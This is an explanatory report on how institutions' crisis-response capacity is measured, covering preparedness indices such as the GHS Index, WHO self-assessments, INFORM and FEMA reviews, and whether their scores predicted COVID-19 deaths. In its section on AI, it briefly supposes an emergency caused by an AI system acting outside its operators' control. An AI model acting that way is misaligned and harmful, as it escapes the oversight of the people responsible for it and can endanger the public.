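# Measuring institutions' capacity to respond to crises, and how AI changes it

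## What crisis-response capacity is and how it can be observed

Crisis-response capacity is the ability of institutions and the public together to detect a crisis, decide what to do about it and act. The institutions include health ministries, weather services, fire brigades, hospitals, broadcasters and the cabinets above them. The definition includes the public because many responses depend on what ordinary people do, such as whether they evacuate, stay indoors, boil water or ignore a siren. A country can have or lack this capacity before a crisis begins, so governments and researchers try to measure it in advance. They score countries' preparedness, time past responses, run exercises and hold inquiries after failures. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in many responses, so these measures also have to capture its effects.

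### Emergencies and crises

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that a consortium of European science academies produced for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises. An emergency, such as a house fire or seasonal flood, is an imminent, serious situation that needs immediate action. Emergencies tend to recur, so professionals can prepare for each type. In a crisis, people perceive a grave danger to what their society values most or to its ability to function, and they must respond at once under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the situation, what probabilities to assign or how to value the possible results.

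Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers (2017), in *The Crisis Approach*, define a crisis by threat, urgency and uncertainty, all of which they treat as matters of shared perception. People may disagree about whether a threat exists, and politicians may emphasize it or play it down. Climate change and future pension deficits are serious threats, but on this account they rarely feel urgent enough to produce a widespread sense of crisis. Boin and his co-authors also distinguish a crisis, in which the worst may still be averted, from a disaster, which is an event that people collectively regard as very harmful. Response capacity matters most after a crisis begins and before it becomes a disaster.

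Crises also differ in how they start. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Strategic crisis management in the EU* (2022) lists sudden-onset crises such as earthquakes, creeping crises that grow out of a slow threat nobody acted on, and protracted crises that wear down the people living through them. An assessor can time the response to an earthquake from a known minute, but has to choose a starting date for a creeping crisis, and that choice can determine whether the response looks fast or slow.

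### The steps of a response

*Leadership in Times of Crisis* (Boin, Kuipers and Overdijk, 2013) lists ten tasks for leaders in a crisis, drawn from earlier case studies and running from early recognition to learning and resilience. *A Public Health Preparedness Logic Model* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) sorts the capabilities European health systems need into five groups: assessment, policy, health services, coordination, and communication with the public. Most items on the two lists fit into a sequence of six steps.

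1. Detect. Someone notices a sign of trouble. In Germany in 2011 the sign was a small cluster of children with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a dangerous complication of some *E. coli* infections.
2. Notify. Whoever noticed tells the authority responsible. The German cluster reached the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, and its investigation uncovered a widespread outbreak.
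3. Interpret and decide. Officials work out what is happening and what could follow, and they choose a course. The institute's staff interviewed patients and ran case-control studies, which compare the sick with the well, to find out how the infection was spreading.
4. Warn. Authorities tell the public what is going on and what to do about it, by whom and why.
5. Act. Institutions and people carry out the measures. When ash from an Icelandic volcano drifted over Europe in 2010, authorities closed airspace and relaxed noise limits so that aircraft could use other airports.
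6. Learn. Responders find out what worked, during the event as well as after it, and change their plans.

The order of the six steps is more logical than chronological. Firefighters act while they are still interpreting the situation, a warning may go out before anyone has settled on a full plan, and agencies coordinate throughout. Still, the sequence shows how a failure in one step can make later steps harmful. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and colleagues describe how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant saw the warning signal but misinterpreted it. They quickly applied the correct remedy for a fault the plant did not have, which made things worse. Baffled, they did it again, until someone found the real cause just in time.

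The steps also leave different kinds of evidence. Detection and notification leave dates, which the 7-1-7 target (seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify, seven to complete the early response) relies on. Decisions can be traced through minutes and emails if someone kept them. There is almost no evidence of what the public understood from a warning unless someone asks them.

### Capacity, performance and outcome

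Two invented countries, Arden and Belmark, face the same new virus. Arden has fast laboratories, full stockpiles and a trained reserve of nurses. Its laboratories confirm the first case on day three, but the cabinet then argues for four weeks before it closes anything. Belmark has one working laboratory and few hospital beds, but its health minister stops large gatherings within five days. By luck, Belmark's main airport is also shut for runway repairs, so few infected travellers arrive. By the end of the year, Arden has lost 900 people per million and Belmark has lost 150.

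Arden ranks ahead of Belmark on an inventory of equipment. Belmark's response performance, meaning what its institutions and public actually did and how fast, was better. Its outcome, meaning the harm that followed, was also better, but partly because its airport was closed. If the airport is open next time, Belmark's few beds could fill in a fortnight. Judging capacity by the death rate would therefore lead to the mistaken advice that Arden should copy Belmark's health system.

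Arden's delay is harder to classify. If its cabinet had no procedure for deciding on incomplete evidence, the delay reveals a gap in capacity that the inventory missed. If the cabinet had a good procedure but ignored it, Arden had the capacity and performed badly. A single event often won't show which of these happened. Stoto and colleagues address part of this problem by separating resources, which they call capacities, from the ability to use them, which they call capabilities. Their example is a country with strong laboratories whose results never reach a decision maker. Response capacity in the full sense includes the ability to use resources, but the resources themselves are much easier to count, and a count of them can be mistaken for a measure of the full capacity.

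Boin, Kuipers and Overdijk separate performance from outcome entirely. They tell an imagined inquiry committee to judge how well leaders carried out their tasks and to disregard the outcome, whether the public remembers a disaster or a miraculous near miss. They do so because too much else affects the outcome, including the size, speed and predictability of the threat, what bystanders and the media do, and the resources available for recovery. The terrible suffering in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 does not show that every organisation involved failed. New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, was seen as a hero after the attacks of September 2001, but his popularity is not evidence of how well he managed the response.

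This is a sound rule for judging one event, but it isn't enough on its own, because showing that the listed tasks reduce harm requires evidence about outcomes. Boin, Kuipers and Overdijk concede that the academic evidence for the importance of leadership in crises is "impressionistic at best". Researchers who write case studies always find some omission that looks fatal in hindsight, but they seldom check how often leaders made the same omission in crises that ended well.

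### Indicators, indices and predictive validity

Response capacity cannot be observed directly, so assessors use observable indicators of it. The number of hospital beds per head, for example, may indicate the ability to treat a surge of patients. A composite index puts many indicators on a common scale, weights them and combines them into one score, in the simplest case a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a rescaled indicator and each *w* its weight. A single score is easier to read than a long list of indicators, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) warns that it is also easy to misread, because users often cannot see how it was calculated.

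The most important test of a preparedness score is its predictive validity, which is how well a score taken before a crisis forecasts performance or outcomes during it. Many assessment tools have a weaker basis. *Tools for Assessment of Country Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* (2021) reviewed 12 tools and listed what a good one needs, including items that validly indicate actual performance, a usable electronic format and some quantitative elements. Few of the 12 met all the criteria.

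In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016) ran such a test on five well-known American indices that rate counties or metropolitan areas, three for resilience to disasters and two for vulnerability. The indices use many of the same measures, such as home ownership, hospital beds, education and income inequality, but their scores agreed less than one would expect. Of the ten pairs of indices, half had correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, some close to zero, and the best-matched pair reached 0.805. Neighbouring counties swapped places in the rankings depending on the index, so a state official's choice of index would have changed which counties received money.

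They then compared the scores with recorded disasters in ten south-eastern states. For each county and event, they used a regression to estimate how far the index score accounted for property losses, deaths and official disaster declarations, allowing for the size of the disaster, the people or property in its path and the year. A resilience index passes if its coefficient is negative and statistically significant, since more resilient counties should lose less, while a vulnerability index should have a positive coefficient. Most of the indices explained property losses, but only some explained deaths and few explained declarations.

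Bakkensen and colleagues acknowledge that the test was partial. They had no good data on recovery, which is half of what resilience means, and most of the indices' makers had never claimed to explain these three outcomes. Explaining past losses is also easier than forecasting new ones. Even so, five theoretically respectable indices differed on which counties were in trouble, and the official could not have known from theory alone which index to trust.

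Timing can also spoil a validity test. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) measures countries' baseline capacity by their 2021 scores on the Global Health Security Index, a widely used preparedness ranking. It rightly separates these scores from what governments did during the pandemic, but the deaths it studies begin in 2020, so the 2021 scores cannot strictly have forecast them.

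Luck also complicates the verdict. When a high-scoring country does badly, a defender of the index can always say the country was unlucky, as Arden's defenders might. The usual solution is to compare many countries so that good and bad luck cancel out. In a pandemic they cancel only partly, because every country faces the same virus and neighbours infect each other.

### Why the evidence stays thin

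Hospitals can judge surgeons by the share of patients who die after an operation, because there are many operations. *The European experience with testing and surveillance during the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) makes this comparison and points out that public health emergencies offer no such statistics. Suppose a good system mishandles 10% of crises and a poor one mishandles 40%. After three crises, the good system has a 73% chance of a clean record (0.9³), and the poor one has a 22% chance (0.6³). A generation of officials may see only three serious crises, and a clean record over three is only modest evidence of quality.

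Crises are rare and differ from one another. To build their model, Stoto and colleagues looked at six European emergencies, including the 2003 heatwave, milk contaminated with melamine and a toxic sludge spill in Hungary. The heatwave required finding frail old people, while the milk required import controls and estimates of how much contaminated chocolate a child might eat. How well an institution handles one of these is weak evidence of how well it would handle the other.

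A score can predict outcomes for one class of event but not for another. The World Health Organization requires countries to rate their own core health capacities every year. *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19 control outcomes?* (2025) recounts a study from before COVID-19 that linked a 10% rise in these ratings to a 14–20% fall in cross-border infectious disease threats. The ratings then failed to predict how well countries controlled COVID-19. *The dynamic preparedness metric* (2025) proposes measuring each country's capacity against its own hazards and vulnerabilities. That seems sensible for known hazards but less helpful for a threat nobody has listed.

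Responsibility is also divided. An epidemic response involves national, regional and local agencies, hospitals, family doctors and often foreign governments, so it is hard to decide whose performance to measure.

A prevented disaster leaves little evidence of success, because there are no deaths to count, there is usually no inquiry, and nobody can rerun the year without the precaution. This distorts the record that researchers work from, since inquiries follow visible failures and the people running them tend to look for more. It also weakens the incentive to build capacity. Leaders who act early risk criticism for doing "too much, too soon", as Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *How COVID-19 exposes the vulnerability of public leaders* observes.

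### Where AI enters

Responders use AI as a tool. SAPEA lists its uses as forecasting, detecting damage from images, summarizing social media, planning evacuation routes, scheduling debris clearance and drafting situation reports. Together, these cover nearly every step of a response.

AI is also a channel between authorities and the public. Some agencies run chatbots for crisis communication, and people also ask about a fire or an outbreak using general-purpose assistants that no emergency service controls. Both provide AI-mediated information, which an AI system has produced, selected, summarised or translated before anyone acts on it. This can affect epistemic security, a society's ability to produce, share and assess reliable information when that process is under threat.

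AI can also cause the emergency, for instance when attackers use a model to break into a power grid or when an AI system acts outside its operators' control. Institutions then have to detect and interpret a kind of event they may never have handled.

These roles can have opposite effects within one response. A tool that scans reports for signs of an outbreak may detect it days earlier but also send officials so many false alarms that they take longer to interpret the real one. A chatbot may translate an evacuation order into forty languages but get the assembly point wrong in three of them. It is therefore more useful to ask at which steps AI raises or lowers capacity, and how anyone would know, than whether it is good or bad for crisis response as a whole.

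The second half of that question is easier to answer for emergencies than for crises. In December 2025, SAPEA judged AI strongest at standardised, data-heavy work in frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires, and poorly suited to new situations without training data or to moral trade-offs. Models have improved since then, but there are still too few past cases to test them on. Anyone can check a flood forecast against the river's level, but SAPEA notes that there is no comparable ground truth for vulnerability or resilience. Even an accurate forecast raises capacity only if the institution uses it in the later steps of its response. For example, two extra hours of notice don't help if the warning has to wait until morning for a signature.

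## How preparedness scores are built

Building a preparedness score means deciding who does the scoring, what counts as evidence and how to turn many answers into one number. The main scores differ on all three. Outside researchers compile the Global Health Security (GHS) Index from public documents. The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on governments to rate themselves, and visiting experts sometimes check the ratings. The INFORM Risk Index combines existing statistics. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has each state choose its own targets and measure itself against them.

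### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first GHS Index in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. Economist Impact, a research company, does the scoring. According to its *GHS Index Methodology* (2021), its researchers answered 171 questions about each of 195 countries for the latest worldwide edition, using laws, government websites, academic publications, news reports and existing datasets. Most questions have yes-or-no answers. A few are scored in steps. For example, a country gets three points if it requires drug tests, background checks and psychological tests for people who work near dangerous pathogens, and one point if it requires only one of these.

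The researchers then rescale every answer to a score out of 100 based on its position between the lowest and highest values, 100 × (*x* − min)/(max − min). A country that scores 3 on a scale of 0 to 4 for the risk of social unrest gets 75. They combine the answers into 96 subindicators, the subindicators into 37 indicators and the indicators into six categories. Three of these cover how well a country prevents outbreaks, detects and reports them, and responds rapidly. The other three cover its health system, its compliance with international norms and its risk environment, which includes the risk of social unrest. The overall score is the plain average of the six.

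In 2019 a panel of experts set the weights, and it gave less weight to health systems and the risk environment than to other categories. Both turned out to matter a lot in the pandemic, so Economist Impact switched to equal weights for 2021, reasoning that all factors should count the same when nobody knows which matter most. It calls these weights neutral, but they are equal only across the six categories. An indicator in the risk category is worth 3.3% of the total score because there are only five of them, while one in rapid response is worth 2.4% because there are seven. Immunization is one of six indicators in its category and consists entirely of vaccination rates, so these rates make up a sixth of a sixth, or 2.8%, of the total. Biosecurity also gets 2.8%, but this is split among five subindicators, from staff vetting to the transport of pathogens. Users who disagree with the weights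 can change them in a published spreadsheet.

The index counts only public evidence. This lets anyone check a score and means officials don't have to fill in another questionnaire, but a government that keeps its biosecurity rules secret may score lower than it deserves. The rule also excludes some of the most useful questions. Economist Impact gives the example of the average time between identifying an emergency and starting to respond, which countries rarely publish. As a result, the index contains almost nothing about speed. Economist Impact invited all 195 governments to correct its draft answers, and 19 replied.

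The newest revision, the 2026 Africa Health Security Index, covers only Africa. Researchers scored 54 countries on 190 questions, and Brown University Pandemic Center (2026), one of the partners, reported that 52 countries had improved by at least one point. The average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, according to GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026). The average for detection and reporting rose from 26.2 to 46.2, while the average for risk environment fell from 43.1 to 41.4.

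These trends depend on how the researchers reconstructed the earlier scores, which GHS Index's *Methodology* explains. They rescaled all three years against the 54 African countries instead of the original 195, so a country's new score isn't comparable with the one it received in the 2021 worldwide edition. For four questions that were new or heavily reworded, they also assumed that a country without a capacity in 2026 had lacked it in 2019 and 2021 too. A country that had such a capacity and lost it would show no change on that question. Four questions out of 190 cannot account for much of the nine-point rise, but any error from this assumption would inflate it.

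### The WHO's self-assessment and external evaluation

Governments rate themselves each year under the International Health Regulations, an agreement on cross-border health threats that binds 196 states. They fill in a questionnaire called SPAR. WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR)* lists its 35 indicators, which are grouped into 15 capacities such as laboratories, surveillance and risk communication. For each indicator, the government picks one of five levels. Under the scoring rule in the United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), the level is divided by five, so level 3 becomes 60%. A capacity's score is the average of its indicators, so a capacity with two indicators at levels 3 and 4 scores 70%. A country at the lowest level on every indicator would therefore report 20%.

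The WHO last revised the questionnaire in 2021, when it used lessons from COVID-19 to expand the list from 13 capacities to 15, and it adjusted two of them after a meeting in 2023. Because of such changes, the United Nations advises caution in comparing scores over time. Coverage is nearly complete, with 99% of the states reporting in 2023.

The voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE) adds an outside opinion. Under WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), it begins with another self-assessment, this time in 19 technical areas. A team of international experts studies the answers, visits the country and discusses the evidence with local officials until they agree on a level for each indicator. At level 1, nothing is in place. At level 3, the capacity exists but may not last. At level 4, it has funding and should last a few years. To reach level 5, a country must also be helping at least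 one other country build the same capacity.

The WHO publishes the results and recommends a new evaluation every four or five years. The 2022 version of the tool is the third since 2016 and is still in use. Laos, for example, volunteered for its second evaluation in 2025, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025).

In both WHO tools, a country reaches a level on an indicator only when it has every attribute of that level and of those below it. A country with four of the five attributes required for level 4 stays at level 3, however good the four are. SPAR then averages the indicators, so a high score on one can hide a low score on another. The JEE team considers each capacity separately and lists the levels side by side.

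### INFORM and its "lack of coping capacity"

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops the INFORM Risk Index with United Nations agencies and humanitarian organisations. The index rates a country's risk of a humanitarian crisis, so response capacity is only one part of it. According to Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, it has three dimensions. Hazard and exposure covers what could happen and how many people are in its path. Vulnerability covers how easily those people would come to harm. Lack of coping capacity has an institutional half, which includes programmes to reduce disaster risk, and an infrastructure half, which covers communications, physical connections and access to health care. A higher score is worse on all three, and the formula is a cube root:

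Risk = ∛(hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)

The overall INFORM score is the geometric mean of its three dimensions, weighted equally. The score alone is a poor measure of response capacity, because a country with weak institutions can have a low risk score if it rarely has floods, earthquakes or wars.

*JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) examined the 2024 version of the index, which had 74 indicators for 191 countries, each on a scale from 0 to 10. INFORM's makers update the data twice a year and review the method annually, and 83% of the data were from the previous four years. However, a high share of the scores under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an earlier United Nations programme for reducing disaster risk, were at least ten years old. INFORM can therefore combine recent figures on a country's mobile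 phones with decade-old scores for its disaster planning.

The auditors also found that the indicators of coping capacity and vulnerability correlated well with the final risk score, while many of the natural hazard indicators correlated weakly or hardly at all. The ranking seems to depend more on how poor and badly governed a country is than on its storms and earthquakes.

### When a strength makes up for a weakness

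Suppose country A scores 8 for hazard, 4 for vulnerability and 2 for lack of coping capacity, while country B scores 5, 5 and 4. The rule for combining these numbers determines which country gets the higher risk score.

| Rule (higher result = greater risk) | Country A (8, 4, 2) | Country B (5, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Geometric mean | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Geometric mean of reversed scores, reversed back | 5.42 | 4.69 |

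With an arithmetic mean, a point gained in one area cancels a point lost in another, so countries with different strengths can get the same score. The GHS Index uses this kind of averaging. In Economist Impact's sample calculation, a country scores only 30 out of 100 for its handling of diseases that pass from animals to people, but a score of 89.3 for biosecurity helps lift its overall prevention score to 64.4. This is reasonable if the two capacities can substitute for each other. It is much less reasonable for successive steps of a response, because good hospitals can't make up for a failure to notice an outbreak until those hospitals are full.

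The geometric mean depends on proportions, so halving any one of the three scores cuts the risk by about 21%, whatever the other two are. Country A comes out safer because its very low score of 2 pulls the product down. High scores in INFORM are bad, so at the top level an unbalanced country gets a lower risk score. When high scores are good, the geometric mean penalizes imbalance, which is how textbooks often describe it.

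The Joint Research Centre justifies multiplication on the grounds that a country no cyclone can reach has zero cyclone risk, while an average could still give it some. This reasoning works well for hazard but is harder to accept for coping capacity, because the formula also gives zero risk to a country with maximum hazard, maximum vulnerability and a perfect coping score. No real government copes perfectly, but the example shows how much strong institutions can lower a country's risk score.

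Within the dimensions, INFORM's makers reverse the scores so that low means risky, take the geometric mean, and then reverse the result. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek approve of this as a way to emphasise the worst component. The last row of the table shows a simpler version for the two countries, which reverses each score by subtracting it from 10 and omits the small constant that INFORM's makers add to avoid zeros. Country A is now the riskier one, so the same six scores have produced a tie and two opposite rankings.

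The choice may matter less in practice. When the auditors varied INFORM's weights, aggregation formulas and treatment of missing data, the scores and risk classes changed little. One likely reason is that countries with weak institutions usually also have poor and vulnerable populations, and when a country's scores are all similar, every kind of mean gives roughly the same result.

### One dataset, two rankings

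Replacing the whole method can have far larger effects. *Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings* (Savelberg, Casali and colleagues, 2025) studied Burkina Faso, where drought, floods and armed conflict overlap and aid agencies have to decide which places to help first. It used 22 indicators to rank the country's 351 communes by social vulnerability in two ways.

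One method was INFORM's, in which researchers use theory to group the indicators, average the indicators within each group, and then average the group scores. The other was the Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI), which uses principal component analysis. This statistical technique finds combinations of indicators that capture as much of the variation between communes as possible. Savelberg and colleagues kept 15 combinations, which covered 90% of the variation. They decided whether a high value of each combination meant more or less vulnerability, and then took a weighted sum.

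Three-quarters of the communes moved more than 100 places between the two rankings. A random shuffle would have moved only about half of them that far, so the two methods agreed less than chance would predict. Many communes were near the top of one list and far down the other, including some that INFORM's method placed among the 20 most vulnerable and SoVI placed below 225th. The researchers found no consistent pattern in which communes moved. Different weights alone seem unlikely to explain this. The decisions about direction may matter more, because counting a strength as a weakness reverses part of the ranking.

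The practical difference would be large. SoVI's ten most vulnerable communes were in three regions and had many displaced people, while INFORM's ten were scattered across the country. There is no independent record of vulnerability to check the lists against, so nobody can say which was right. The study covers a single country in the middle of a conflict and leaves out the hazard dimension. It also used ordinary averages, so it did not test INFORM's cube root. Still, these two rankings came from the same data, whereas the American indices that Bakkensen and colleagues compared used some different inputs.

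Savelberg and colleagues object to both methods because they let unrelated things offset each other. They ask whether access to television helps a commune cope with an influx of displaced people, a question that can't be answered with statistics. Economist Impact also publishes weights from principal component analysis for the GHS Index, but warns users not to rank countries by them because the technique ignores how important an indicator is.

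### FEMA's assessments and the problem of self-scoring

FEMA's system leaves most of the judgement to the governments being assessed. After the failures during Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a law in 2006 requiring states to report on their preparedness. States, territories, cities and tribes that receive FEMA's preparedness grants first list the threats they face and set their own targets for 32 capabilities, such as mass search and rescue or public warning. They then estimate how far they meet the targets, describe the gaps and report what federal money has achieved. FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a February notice, proposed to continue the exercise unchanged. The agency expected 256 respondents to spend a total of 88,779 hours a year on it, or nearly 350 hours each.

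In a December 2025 report, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared ten states that had suffered recent hurricanes, fires or floods. The share of response targets that a state said it could meet ranged from 12% to 90%. These percentages are a poor way to rank states, because each state sets its own targets. A state that aims to restore water to 500,000 homes within three days but can manage only 300,000 misses its target, while one that aims for 50,000 and can manage 60,000 meets it. States can therefore raise their percentage by aiming lower, and the most ambitious may look the worst. The figures are more useful for following one state over several years, provided it doesn't change its targets.

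GAO found that six of these states paid for between 42% and 74% of their emergency management staff with FEMA grants, so FEMA funds the jobs of many of the officials whose work it reviews. This may bias the states' answers, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A state that wants more money has a reason to report large gaps, but it also has a reason to show that earlier grants worked, and FEMA's form has space for both. GAO did not report that any state had distorted its figures, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a state reported 40% because it was accurate or because it might influence funding.

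The WHO's tools create similar incentives. One stated purpose of a JEE is to help countries engage with current and prospective donors, who may favor countries with greater need or countries where their money will have a lasting effect. The visiting experts and the demand for documents are a real check on these incentives, and the WHO suggests using JEE results to validate SPAR. But the experts and their hosts agree on the levels by consensus, and in most years a country reports only through SPAR.

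Documents are also limited evidence of capacity, because a ministry can produce a plan without buying the equipment in it or training anyone to follow it. On the JEE's indicator for legal instruments, a country can reach level 4 by reviewing its laws in every sector and revising them where needed, even if no official has ever used them in an outbreak. The GHS Index awards points for completing a JEE and publishing the results, which rewards openness regardless of what the evaluators found.

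Assessors have tried to reduce this problem. The top JEE level requires that a country has tested and exercised the capacity. The 2026 Africa index gives three points for a national emergency plan with evidence of funding and two for a plan without it. The earlier editions did not make this distinction. Funding is better evidence than a plan alone, but it still shows only that someone intends to act.

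### What an inventory is good for

Economist Impact responds to much of this criticism by saying that the GHS Index describes existing capacities and is not a predictive measure, although GHS Index has since publicised a study that linked higher scores to lower COVID-19 mortality. This is a good defence of the individual items. If a country has no reliable way to get samples from rural clinics to a laboratory, its health ministry should know, however the answer is weighted or averaged. A reader who ignores the total and goes through the list avoids most of the problems with weights and means.

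A ministry can't tell from a list of gaps where to start, however. A JEE report gives three to five priority actions for each of 19 areas, or 57 to 95 in total. A government that can afford ten of them has to judge which would prevent the most harm, the same judgement the index makers avoided when they gave everything equal weight. Making that judgement well requires evidence from real emergencies. COVID-19 provided some for epidemics, but anyone who draws up a similar list for emergencies caused by AI has far fewer cases to learn from.

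## Whether preparedness scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 was the first large test of the preparedness scores. By the end of 2021, almost every country in the GHS Index had experienced a large outbreak or shut its borders to avoid one. Some researchers have since reported that well-prepared countries did worse, others that preparedness made no difference, and others that it saved lives. They disagree mainly because they counted deaths differently and compared different countries.

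### Excess mortality

Countries with few tests and weak death registers miss many COVID-19 deaths, because the official count includes only those that someone diagnosed, certified and reported. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which countries with weak surveillance commonly under-reported these deaths by a factor of 50 to 100. A post-mortem study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

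Good laboratories and complete registers raise a country's preparedness score, but they also raise its official death toll, because fewer deaths go unrecorded. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that countries with better scores recorded their infections and deaths more completely. Comparing official counts can therefore make a prepared country look worse than one that hardly tested anyone.

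Excess mortality avoids the problem of diagnosis by counting deaths from every cause:

Excess mortality = (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Daeil Jang and colleagues estimate expected deaths by fitting a straight line to each country's annual deaths from 2015 to 2019 and extending it. If the line predicts 100,000 deaths for 2021 and 112,000 people die, excess mortality is 12%. Other researchers report the extra deaths per 100,000 people. Both measures include people who died because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go to a hospital.

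Subtracting official COVID-19 deaths from observed deaths before calculating the excess leaves only the excess deaths that weren't officially attributed to COVID-19. In 2020 and 2021 this remainder was close to zero in the advanced economies that Jang and colleagues studied, but the median in emerging economies was about 10%. They attribute the emerging economies' excess to disrupted health care and other strains. But undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths would produce the same pattern, and these figures can't be used to tell the two causes apart.

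Excess mortality is also an imperfect measure, because the expected number of deaths is an estimate and a different baseline gives a different excess. Many countries don't register all their deaths, and the published figures for nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia come from statistical models. The countries with the lowest preparedness scores often have no reliable count of how many people died.

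A fair test of preparedness also has to account for age, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and rich countries have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study of 177 countries and territories, estimated that age structure accounted for about 47% of the differences between countries in the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die.

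### The early studies

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million in the first half of 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. The correlation was +0.31 for the GHS Index and +0.37 for the JEE, the WHO's external evaluation, though it should be negative if preparedness saves lives. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, found that the index also failed to predict responses among the OECD's mostly rich member countries. The United States became the standard example because it ranked first on the index and had one of the world's largest reported death tolls.

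Timing is part of the explanation. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. The correlation between their scores and reported death rates was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Undercounting is unlikely to explain a swing this large among countries that mostly have good registers. A more likely reason is that the virus reached some countries months before others, so the early figures partly reflected which countries were hit first. But the sample was small, and a later cut-off date could have changed the correlation again.

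Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, studied the first wave in 85 countries. Higher preparedness scores correlated strongly with worse outcomes, but this effect almost disappeared once they allowed for other variables. They concluded that the apparent harm from preparedness came largely from older populations, earlier outbreaks and misclassified deaths, combined with overly simple statistics.

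The early studies therefore support only the conclusion that high-scoring countries had reported more deaths by mid-2020. They are weak evidence that preparation was useless, and the evidence that it was harmful is weaker still.

### Adjusting for age and undercounting

Bollyky and colleagues studied infection rates and infection-fatality ratios separately up to September 2021. They used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, which had already corrected them for under-reporting. After removing the estimated effects of background conditions such as age, season, altitude, income and body weight, they tested the remaining variation against 12 measures of preparedness, including the JEE, the GHS Index and their components. None of the measures had a meaningful association with either outcome.

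A year later Ledesma and colleagues also used IHME's estimates, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and got the opposite answer. They adjusted for age with a comparative mortality ratio:

Ratio = excess deaths / Σ (reference death rate at age *i* × country's population at age *i*)

The denominator is the number of deaths a country would have had if each of its age groups had died at the same rate as in the United States, the reference country. A ratio above 1 means the country did worse than the United States after adjusting for age.

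Suppose the reference country lost 0.5 people per thousand under 65 and 10 per thousand over 65. At those rates, a young country of 10 million people, with 500,000 over 65, would have 9,750 deaths, and an old country of the same size, with 2 million over 65, would have 24,000. If each had 15,000 excess deaths, their crude death rates would be identical, but the young country's ratio would be 1.54 and the old country's 0.63.

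The correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was +0.11 before this adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. With national income held constant, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, a noticeable difference given the average ratio of 1.79. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results with the 2019 edition of the index, so the 2021 scores did not simply reflect what countries had built during the pandemic.

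A correlation of −0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation between countries unexplained. The United States, first on the index, had a worse ratio than 40 of the other 56 high-income countries. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Because Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, they lowered the usual cut-off for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.0009 to avoid false positives. After the adjustment for income, the overall score had a p-value of 0.0015, above the new cut-off. The only one of the six categories to meet it was the risk environment, which includes government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure.

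The larger problem is that the result depends on which death estimates are used. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, the income-adjusted coefficients became +0.07 and +0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. Most of the difference lies in countries scoring below 40, where IHME's death estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely more heavily on official counts, which miss many deaths in these countries. That is plausible, and the Zambian study supports it, but a model that uses a country's wealth or health system to estimate missing deaths can also create a link with preparedness that nobody has observed. Better death registers in low-scoring countries would resolve this in a way that another regression on the same estimates would not.

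Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, but they reported the null results in the abstract.

The disagreement between two teams that both used IHME's estimates is harder to explain. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for more background conditions and split mortality into infection rates and death rates among infected people. Preparedness may have had an effect on each that was too small to detect separately. Alternatively, Ledesma and colleagues may have adjusted for too few of these conditions. In 2024, Joseph Dieleman, Bollyky and others from their team argued that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for national income.

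The objection matters because rich countries have both higher scores and lower age-adjusted mortality. *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, an analysis of selected countries, finds that age-standardised excess deaths were clearly lower in countries with higher incomes, though the slope may flatten among the richest. An extra $5,000 per person probably makes far more difference to a country that has $1,000 per person than to one that has $60,000. A regression that treats the two increases as equal can leave some of the effect of poverty unaccounted for, and may attribute it to the preparedness score instead.

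### Islands and non-islands

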